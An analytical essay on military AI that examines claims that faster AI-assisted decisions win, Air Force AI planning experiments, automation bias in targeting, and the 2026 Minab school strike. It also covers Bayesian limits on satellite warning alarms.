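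## Whether acting faster wins

In *Agentic AI*, Nina Armagno and Kim Crider (2026) argue forcefully that the side that decides faster will control space. Both are retired Space Force generals who are now partners at Elara Nova, a space consultancy. They argue that constellations of thousands of satellites will soon be too complex for people to manage, and that China is spending billions on agentic AI. They write that superiority "will belong to the nation that fields it first".

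The argument has three premises. The first is that the side with the faster decision cycle gains the initiative, so its opponent can only react. The second is that AI shortens the cycle without making decisions worse. The third is that opponents will automate whatever anyone else automates. If all three are true, a country that holds back will lose. American officers call the goal "decision advantage", which means making sound decisions sooner than an opponent can.

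### Boyd's loop

The first premise usually goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. He described the decision cycle as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). A pilot sees an enemy aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, picks a countermove and makes it. If the pilot does this faster than the enemy, the enemy is always responding to a position the pilot has already left.

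People often reduce Boyd's theory to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", as INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, complained. Boyd never published the theory in full. He left mostly briefing slides, which the Air Force's university later printed as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. According to Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, most of the US armed services adopted only the loop's four steps, as a convenient description of command and control, and only the Marine Corps accepted the rest.

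Much of the rest of Boyd's theory is about orientation, a person's picture of the world, which comes from inherited traits, culture, past experience and new information. Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main point of effort. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes his 1995 sketch of the loop, in which orientation sits at the centre and directly guides observation and action. A crew that has trained for what it is seeing can act quickly, without stopping to decide, because its picture of the situation is good.

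A crew that misunderstands the situation can act just as fast as one that understands it. If its members are sure that an approaching satellite is hostile, they will look for signs of an attack and may mistake a stuck thruster for one, and faster software would only lead them to make that mistake sooner.

A force can also gain time by slowing its opponent down. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* argues that doubt and uncertainty make an opponent's decisions slower and worse, mainly by delaying orientation. A few cheap decoys might therefore help as much as a better computer. Boyd was wary of trying to fix bad command by buying equipment. *Organic Design for Command and Control*, his 1987 briefing, opens with failures such as the evacuation of Saigon, and criticizes the armed forces for responding with more sensors, computers, satellites and "fusion centers", categories that would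 also cover much of what the Pentagon is buying today.

Some advocates of AI do take orientation seriously. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects machines to shape more of it. On this view, a force wins by filtering information, putting its own options in order and committing early, which limits what its opponent can do. This is a better argument than one based on speed alone, and Annett also recommends measuring the quality of decisions. But Annett says these methods leave political leaders less opportunity to intervene, which is a serious drawback if they are trying to stop a war.

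### One fast step in a slow sequence

Software can greatly shorten the time a force takes to respond to an event while barely affecting the tempo of its campaign. Tempo is the rate at which the force completes whole operations, including planning, moving, attacking, checking the results and resupplying.

The table shows why, with the example of an air strike on a fixed target. The planning times come from an Air Force experiment in which staff produced three plans in 16 minutes and software produced ten in eight seconds. The other times are illustrative.

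| Step | Staff alone, three plans | Software, three plans | Software, ten plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the target | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Draw up plans | 16 min | 8 s | 8 s |
| Commander studies the plans, 5 minutes each | 15 min | 15 min | 50 min |
| Aircraft reach the target | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Check the result | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 131 min | about 115 min | about 150 min |

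Planning becomes 120 times faster, but the whole strike takes only about 12 percent less time. By Amdahl's law, if a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole sequence becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Planning takes up 16/131 of the total time, so f is about 0.12, and even instant planning would make the strike only about 1.14 times as fast.

In the last column, the strike takes longer than it did without the software because the commander has ten plans to study. Showing the commander only the software's top three would save that time, but, as with Agent Network, the commander would never see the other seven.

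The result is very different when deciding is the slow step. Suppose a satellite needs one second to detect jamming and another to change frequency, but an operator takes ten minutes to approve the change. Software that changes frequency without waiting for approval removes nearly all the delay. Speed also matters when a launcher is about to drive off or many missiles arrive together. So the first premise holds for some decisions, mostly defensive ones with short deadlines, but is much weaker for a campaign that lasts weeks.

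Advocates' favourite historical example is the German attack on France in 1940. An article in Small Wars Journal compares AI agents to the radios that let German tanks, infantry and aircraft coordinate faster than the French could. The comparison is good in that the radios helped separate units act together, which is worth more than making each tank fire sooner. But the Germans also attacked through the Ardennes, where the French did not expect the main attack. As Boyd would have said, the French misunderstood the situation, and faster radios alone would not have corrected that.

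AI might do more to speed up operations by taking on routine staff work. American air headquarters issue their orders through a 72-hour planning cycle. At the Air & Space Forces Association's conference in February 2026, a Google manager suggested that much of this cycle consists of typing in data and revising slides and documents, which language models could do much faster. Google sells such models, but the suggestion is plausible. Even with faster planning, an air campaign could go no faster than crews could repair aircraft and bring up bombs.

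### How well the fast plans worked

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments to test whether AI can plan well as well as quickly, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each lasts two weeks and takes place in Las Vegas. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command and control into 52 separate choices, and each DASH examines one. Software teams write a tool for that choice while battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during operations, test it and ask for changes. In May 2026, a larger experiment called MASH combined three of the choices.

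| Experiment | Choice | Time without AI | Time with AI | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What can we do about this object? | Not published | One-seventh of the unaided average | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits this target? | 16 min for three plans | 8 s for ten plans | Similar to people's; 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What full plan would support the attack? | About 19 min | Under 1 min | People 48%, best tool 97% |
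| MASH, May 2026 | All three | 50 to 60 min per task, by one officer's account | Five or six tasks in the same time | Not published |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated battle unaided, then faced a similar one with tools from five software teams. Henley (2025) reports in the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the software also produced three times as many valid answers and dealt with more than twice as many problems. People usually do better at a second attempt, though, and Henley mentions no group that did both rounds unaided. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold gain, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

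DASH 2 produced far more options than anyone could read. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the series, said at a conference that September that some of the machine plans would not have worked. In one of his examples, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) notes that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than blatant ones.

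Claude's remarks and the official finding that software was as accurate as people can both be correct, because people make bad plans too. But when software produces more options, the same error rate leaves more invalid ones to find. If 70 percent of 300 options are valid, somebody has to find the 90 or so that are not. Claude blamed the two-week deadline for writing the software and expected later versions to do better. The Pentagon estimated that a single correction could have raised one company's share of valid options from 70 percent to more than 90.

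Even the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures that the software made each plan 400 times faster, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. The two figures may measure different things.

The most impressive figures come from DASH 3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes how six companies and one military team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on whole plans, including refuelling, electronic warfare and support from space. The best tool's plans were valid 97 percent of the time, and the operators' plans 48 percent. This compares the best tool with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best of each or the average of each, but Henley gives no average for the seven tools.

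Ohlund gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had to remember about 20 pages of unfamiliar material under pressure, a task that suits a computer. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for use.

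The Air Force wants this software and scored the plans itself. An outside judge and published rules for deciding when a plan is "valid" would make the results more convincing. DASH 3 also did little to test for the kind of mistake Claude had described, such as sending heat-seeking weapons into cloud. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. A tool could therefore score 97 percent and still make that kind of mistake undetected.

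*The Machine Staff*, an article in War on the Rocks, gives the best sceptical reading, though it accepts that the software was impressive. It argues that real data will be incomplete and that an enemy will deliberately corrupt them with decoy formations and false signals. A headquarters that has replaced most of its analysts with software might then process a false picture very efficiently, and its remaining officers might forget how to plan without the network. The article still favours smaller staffs, as long as headquarters keep the experienced people who can challenge a plan.

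Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, worries that staffs will trust whatever they can count, and cites as a warning Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary who used enemy "body counts" to measure progress in Vietnam. The number of valid options per minute could mislead in the same way, because a plan may be valid in that the aircraft have enough fuel and still be a poor idea.

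MASH matters because commanders need many choices in a row to be right. The choice that DASH 3 tested is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, according to Breaking Defense. If every step were right 97 percent of the time and nobody corrected errors, about two-thirds of the plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). People would catch some errors, but doing so would use up some of the time saved.

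Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* is the official account of MASH. About 100 people took part, according to the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, including Space Force personnel for the first time in the series. The participants looked for flaws in the software's reasoning while its developers sat behind them, so they were helping to build the tools they were evaluating. The figure of five or six tasks an hour comes from one captain, who was comparing his team's performance with its own a week earlier. Ohlund spoke only of "initial trends" in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), because his team was still analysing the data.

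A later DASH, with a Space Force officer in charge of the crew, gave participants ambiguous problems with no perfect answer and changed the rules of engagement as they worked. This is a more useful test than counting plans. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or validity, but quotes Ohlund as saying that the future "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". So far, the experiments make it very likely that software can draft options faster than people when someone has prepared the data, but they do not establish that it makes better decisions against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

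### Will opponents automate anyway?

Armagno and Crider's evidence about China consists mainly of Manus, a Chinese AI agent, and the network of computing satellites that a Chinese company and a provincial institute began launching in 2025. Manus is a commercial assistant and the satellites are a civil project, so we can't infer from either whether China would let software attack a satellite without human approval.

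Other advocates make the same appeal. An article on war planning from Harvard's Belfer Center acknowledges that much is still unknown about how AI agents would perform when communications are disrupted, but cites Chinese competition as a reason to adopt them sooner. Two executives at Scale AI, which does substantial business with the Pentagon, helped write a call for "agentic warfare" in War on the Rocks, and they disclose that interest. They may still be right, but firms and officers in both the United States and China have the same reasons to emphasize the other country's progress.

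Chinese official writing describes the same pressure. The 2019 defence white paper warned that new technology might take China's armed forces by surprise. In 2017, the American researcher Elsa Kania reported that some Chinese military thinkers expected a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes too fast for people to follow. In a December 2021 position paper, the government urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned of miscalculation and wider conflict. The government wrote this paper for diplomats, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese commanders would behave.

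Chinese procurement documents suggest another motive for buying AI. According to *The Machine Staff*, they present decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in the officer corps. A force with this motive would probably keep buying AI even if the United States stopped. It would also be an inviting target for deception, and the article warns the United States not to copy this approach.

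### When restraint can hold

In a "security dilemma", each state arms itself to feel safer, but this alarms the other and leaves both less safe. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to let software attack satellites without a person approving each attack. If only one automates, it gains 5 points from being faster and the slower country loses 5. If both automate, these effects cancel. Each country that automates also adds a risk of accidental war, which lowers both countries' scores by 2 points. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In each cell, A's result comes first.

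| | B requires approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A requires approval | 0, 0 | −7, 3 |
| A automates | 3, −7 | −4, −4 |

A does better by automating whether B holds back (3 rather than 0) or automates (−4 rather than −7). The same is true for B, so both automate and end up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither automated. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it describes space warfare accurately, the advocates are right that one country cannot escape it by holding back alone.

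The result depends on the first premise, because it changes with how much the faster side gains. Suppose a country that automates alone gains only 1 point from speed, perhaps because the victim could retaliate by other means, but the victim still loses 5 from being slow. Automating alone now yields −1 instead of 3. A therefore does best to require approval if B does, though it still does best to automate if B automates. Restraint is now stable as long as each country trusts the other, and with these numbers A should hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure that B is doing so.

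It is hard to be confident that a rival's satellite waits for human approval before it acts. A satellite that waits looks just like one that doesn't, and its owner could change it overnight with new software. Inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can check the code inside a secret weapon.

Repeated dealings can also make restraint stable, even with the original numbers. Suppose each country holds back until the other automates, and then automates permanently. A country that cheats by automating first gains 3 points at once but loses 4 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, cheating leaves it worse off when 3 < 4d/(1 − d), or when d is greater than about 0.43. If the other side takes two rounds to notice, d has to be greater than about 0.65. Faster detection therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, but the threat of later losses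 doesn't deter a country that expects its first attack to end the contest.

Spare satellites and backup communication links may be a better protection, because they require no trust. They also give a country less reason to race to automate, because they help it survive a first strike. If they reduced the loss from being slow from 5 points to 1, with the gain from speed also at 1, a country facing an automated opponent would get −3 if it required human approval and −4 if it automated too. It would then do better to keep human approval whatever its opponent did.

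The table also treats automation as one choice, but a country chooses separately for each task. Software that spots an odd manoeuvre early or moves a satellite to another frequency threatens nobody, so an opponent has little reason to answer it with automated weapons. Armagno and Crider want people to keep the final decision within the kill chain, even though they say milliseconds can decide a mission. A person cannot approve an attack in milliseconds, so these positions are consistent only if machine speed is for tasks other than choosing to attack. The United States could buy almost everything they ask for, including better data networks and software to manage satellites, and still require a person to approve each attack on another country's satellite.

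## Whether people can check recommendations at machine speed

A rule that a person must approve each attack does little good if that person cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The reviewer needs enough time, some information that did not come from the software, the competence to judge it, and real power to refuse. Armed forces can adopt the rule without meeting these conditions.

Suppose software has labelled a building on an analyst's screen as a command post. Given five minutes and a recent photograph from another source, a trained analyst might notice ambulances and realize that the building is a hospital. Without the photograph, even five hours wouldn't help, because the analyst could only reread the label. Someone with no training might see the ambulances and not realize what they mean. And analysts will seldom refuse the software's recommendations if they have to justify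 every refusal, but never an approval, to an impatient general.

Checking a recommendation takes time and an independent source of information, and which of these people lack depends on the job. An officer approving a boost-phase shot might have 30 seconds, and nothing to check the alarm against except the satellites that raised it. Staff planning an air campaign may have weeks, but if they all consult the same database, none of them can catch its mistakes.

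### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a hospital. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

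The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice in favor of their own judgment, sometimes even when they have evidence that the program is more reliable. Distrust can also be correct, as it was when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a satellite warning in 1983.

Better software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Checking starts to feel like a waste of time when it rarely finds a mistake. If one recommendation in five is wrong and each check takes ten minutes, an analyst finds a mistake about every 50 minutes. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding a mistake takes nearly 17 hours.

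An analyst can accept a wrong answer without being biased, though. Suppose software is right 95 percent of the time, an analyst working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and the analyst cannot tell which answers are doubtful. Always accepting the software's answer then produces 5 mistakes in 100 instead of 20. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on the software about as much as its accuracy justifies.

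### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested this on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under, who had attended university. This comparison group came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. That survey had found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to trust it too much. The pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

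Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds in which they saw each picture for seven or ten seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

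| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is about twice the second because it covers only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

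Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI help explain the cadets' result, but they acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. The cadets also changed their answers about half as often as the public, whatever kind of advice they received. Some of their resistance to bad advice may therefore be confidence in their first answer.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, which is a better sign of calibration. The young public hardly distinguished between the two. But the "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often. The cadets were responding sensibly to what the experimenters told them, and in a real headquarters they might respond the same way to a supplier's exaggerated claims.

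The aversion figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. With two possible answers and random advice, the AI would contradict the cadet in only about half of these, yet the analysis includes 516. The 44 percent therefore probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The automation bias counts don't have this problem, because a cadet can switch to the wrong answer only after first giving the right one.

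The experiment has other limits. Its participants were students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Participants identified one aircraft at a time in a survey that took about 12 minutes, with no fatigue, no superior demanding an answer and nobody's life at risk. The design couldn't measure errors of omission.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study with a more realistic tool, tested a replica of an AI targeting aid on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. According to its abstract, as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, especially when an attack would do great harm to civilians. Features that explained the software's reasoning reduced the aversion.

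This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey software. But they were most cautious when the scenario told them that many civilians were at risk, and that caution can't help when the screen shows no civilians. Explanations are useful only if they help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

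### Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the plane was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the right data, which showed a plane climbing along a commercial route and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew still had to work out what it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

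The displays made this harder. The captain's large screens didn't show altitude, so he depended on operators who read it from smaller displays. They told him the plane was descending. Another operator reported a military transponder code, which probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left.

The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unknowingly distort the data. During a gun battle, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He also had reason to fear waiting, because a year earlier Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark, which had not fired to defend itself. The airliner might have been saved if the crew had trusted the machine's data more, or if a screen had shown its altitude rising.

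During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, software in the American Patriot air-defence system misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, because the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

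The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot's criteria for recognizing this type of missile were too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had little to check it against, because the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed and the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. Kahn and colleagues point out that when procedures tell operators to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organization that wrote them rather than with operator bias.

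The Patriot crews' job was even harder because real threats were rare. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties in the main phase of the war, but Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If software mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms, nearly as many as there were real missiles. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong almost half the time, even though the software had classified 99.98 percent of the sorties correctly.

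### A thousand targets in a day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the largest known test of AI-assisted targeting. According to press reports that Kahn and colleagues cite, Central Command used Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and recommends targets and weapons, to give senior commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that staff used Maven to do much of the work of preparing target lists in several minutes instead of hours.

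One person reviewing a thousand targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, but a team can review many targets at the same time. The number of reviewers on duty must be at least the number of targets multiplied by the minutes spent on each, divided by the minutes available. At 20 minutes per target, a thousand targets a day would require 1,000 × 20 ÷ 1,440, or about 14 people working continuously.

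| Time spent on each target | Reviewers on duty, if all the work takes one day | Reviewers on duty, if it takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 14 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 14 |

Keeping 14 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 42 people in eight-hour shifts. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist and a lawyer each needed 20 minutes, the total would be 126. That is a lot of people, but a large headquarters could find them. Many targets, such as naval bases, are also fixed, so staff can review them before a war begins.

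The number of targets therefore doesn't prove that review was nominal, but review could still have been inadequate because some steps can't be divided among many people. If one commander had to approve every target personally within the day, they would have had 86 seconds for each, even without breaks.

Lavender is an Israeli program that searched databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision, how much doubt to tolerate, before operators saw any names.

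### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation. The Iranian authorities put the total at 168 (Amnesty International, *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026).

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Reuters reported as early as 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg that the full inquiry had been nearly finished for months, but advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans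 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). In late November the Pentagon had still given no cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

The main official findings so far come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which reported in September. The mission concluded that the strike was aimed at the school building, not the military compound next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects the mission's findings.

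#### Outdated intelligence

The strongest evidence concerns outdated information. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a military site. But commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the compound and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

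Published accounts differ on what information the planners had. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times report that targeting staff used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the pitch and the walls, so either the imagery was older than that or someone missed them. In the UN mission's account, reported in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly. Both accounts could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more believable if the database listed the building as military.

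#### The software

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* points out that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Staff entered the site with its old classification, and it then appeared among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame.

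If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, a kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment couldn't measure. Staff saw no warning and assumed there was nothing to warn about, but the software wasn't doing the check they expected. This could happen without anyone blindly trusting a recommendation, if two groups each did their own job and believed the other was checking the age of the data.

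Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They might have flagged the Minab entry as old, but they could not have found the analyst's remarks from 2019 unless someone had connected the two systems.

#### Human approval

Under US doctrine, a target passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before an attack. It is not publicly known which of them examined the Minab file, what they saw or how long they spent. Officials said the order for an overwhelming first strike had shortened the time for finalizing targets.

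They also said Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews, which include mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, were optional but had become routine. Officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab, but it was probably one of the best chances to catch the mistake, because the team's job was to look for civilians and the evidence was visible in commercial images.

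The Minab strike shows why the time spent on each target is an incomplete measure of oversight. A reviewer with a recent photograph might have noticed the football pitch within a minute, but one who had only the database could have checked all day without finding the mistake. The Israeli personnel's caution about civilian deaths would not have helped either, because the file described a military building.

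Speed was probably a contributing cause, but the database had already been wrong for years, and slower peacetime procedures had not corrected it. The rush left less time to notice the error before the attack, and the staff cuts removed people who might have checked.

### Records that would show whether people checked

The Pentagon could show how well people reviewed the first day's targets by releasing redacted records. The most useful would be logs of who opened each target's file, how long they kept it open, which satellite images they looked at and when those images were taken. If an officer approved 200 targets with one command, the logs should show that. Duty rosters would show whether there were 14 reviewers or two. Written advice from lawyers and civilian-harm specialists would show whether anyone had considered the people nearby. The dates of intelligence reviews would show how many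 other old entries were on the list.

Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Investigators can learn from interviews why staff expected Maven to flag old data, but interviews are a poor way to find out how many seconds someone spent on one file among hundreds.

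The number of targets that reviewers rejected would be weak evidence of how well they checked. If they rejected 1 percent, the recommendations may have been very good or the reviewers may have been barely looking. One way to tell is to add false targets to an exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80 percent, and also find 20 real errors. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, there were probably about 25 in total, so about five got through. A headquarters that ran this test regularly would know before a war whether its reviewers could keep up.

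Congress may obtain some of these answers. In October 2026 a draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would have required the Pentagon to give a committee the Minab report within 30 days of finishing it, and the Senate's draft contained similar language. The House wording is weak because the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon maintains that the inquiry is still under way.

### Whether AI could protect civilians better

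People made most of the mistakes in these cases, and better software might have prevented some of them. Aegis had the right data about the airliner, and a program that compared old target files with new images could have flagged the school. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, in a perfect world, software would handle technical details and leave people more time for strategic choices and for complying with the laws of war. The argument is serious because tired people reading thousands of files will make mistakes that software could catch.

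The software helps more if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the people. Suppose 100 civilian buildings are wrongly on a target list, and a reviewer and a program each miss 10 percent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one building gets past both. If both rely on the same outdated database, they will miss the same ten, and the second check will make people more confident in the list without catching any more errors. At Minab, a program that looked at recent imagery would have been a real second check, unlike one that looked only at the database entry.

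The number of mistaken attacks also depends on what commanders do with the time AI saves. Suppose staff without AI can prepare 200 targets a day and 2 percent of them are wrong, which means four mistaken attacks a day. With AI they prepare 1,000 a day and 1 percent are wrong, which means ten. If the commander would have attacked the same 1,000 targets over five days without AI, then AI cuts the total from 20 mistakes to ten. But commanders who can prepare more targets may attack more of them, and a slower campaign gives families time to leave and staff a chance to correct the list after the first mistake.

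## False alarms from warning satellites

Somebody could have rephotographed the buildings on the American target lists for Iran, but a crew watching for a nuclear attack has only sensor readings. Almost everything that resembles an attack turns out to be something else. This is mainly because nuclear attacks are so rare, and better sensors solve only part of the problem.

### Why most alarms are false

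Suppose each event a warning system evaluates has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a nuclear attack. The system's satellites detect every attack but also raise an alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless events. These numbers are invented. In 100,000 events there will be about one attack and 100 false alarms. An officer who knows only that the alarm has sounded should therefore put the chance of an attack at 1 in 101, or about 1 percent, even though the satellites classify 99.9 percent of events correctly.

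Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(attack | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior, the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, d is the chance that the sensors detect a real attack, and f is the chance that they raise an alarm for a harmless event. With the numbers above, the result is 0.00001 ÷ 0.00101, or about 0.0099.

A second sensor, such as a radar, that is just as accurate but fails for different reasons would raise an alarm for only 1 in 1,000 of the satellites' false alarms. For 100 false alarms, that is 0.1 on average. That leaves one real attack for every 0.1 false alarms, so when both sensors agree, the chance of an attack is about 91 percent. If the radar would detect 99 out of 100 attacks but shows nothing after a satellite alarm, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

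The gain from using two sensors depends on their being independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. The gain shrinks quickly if some false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a shared database or a bug in software that processes data from both.

| Share of each sensor's false alarms that also affect the other | Chance of an attack when both raise an alarm |
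|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 percent | 48% |
| 10 percent | 9% |
| All | 1% |

In the second row, one of the satellites' 100 false alarms comes from a shared fault. Such alarms are then about as common as real attacks, so the chance falls to roughly half.

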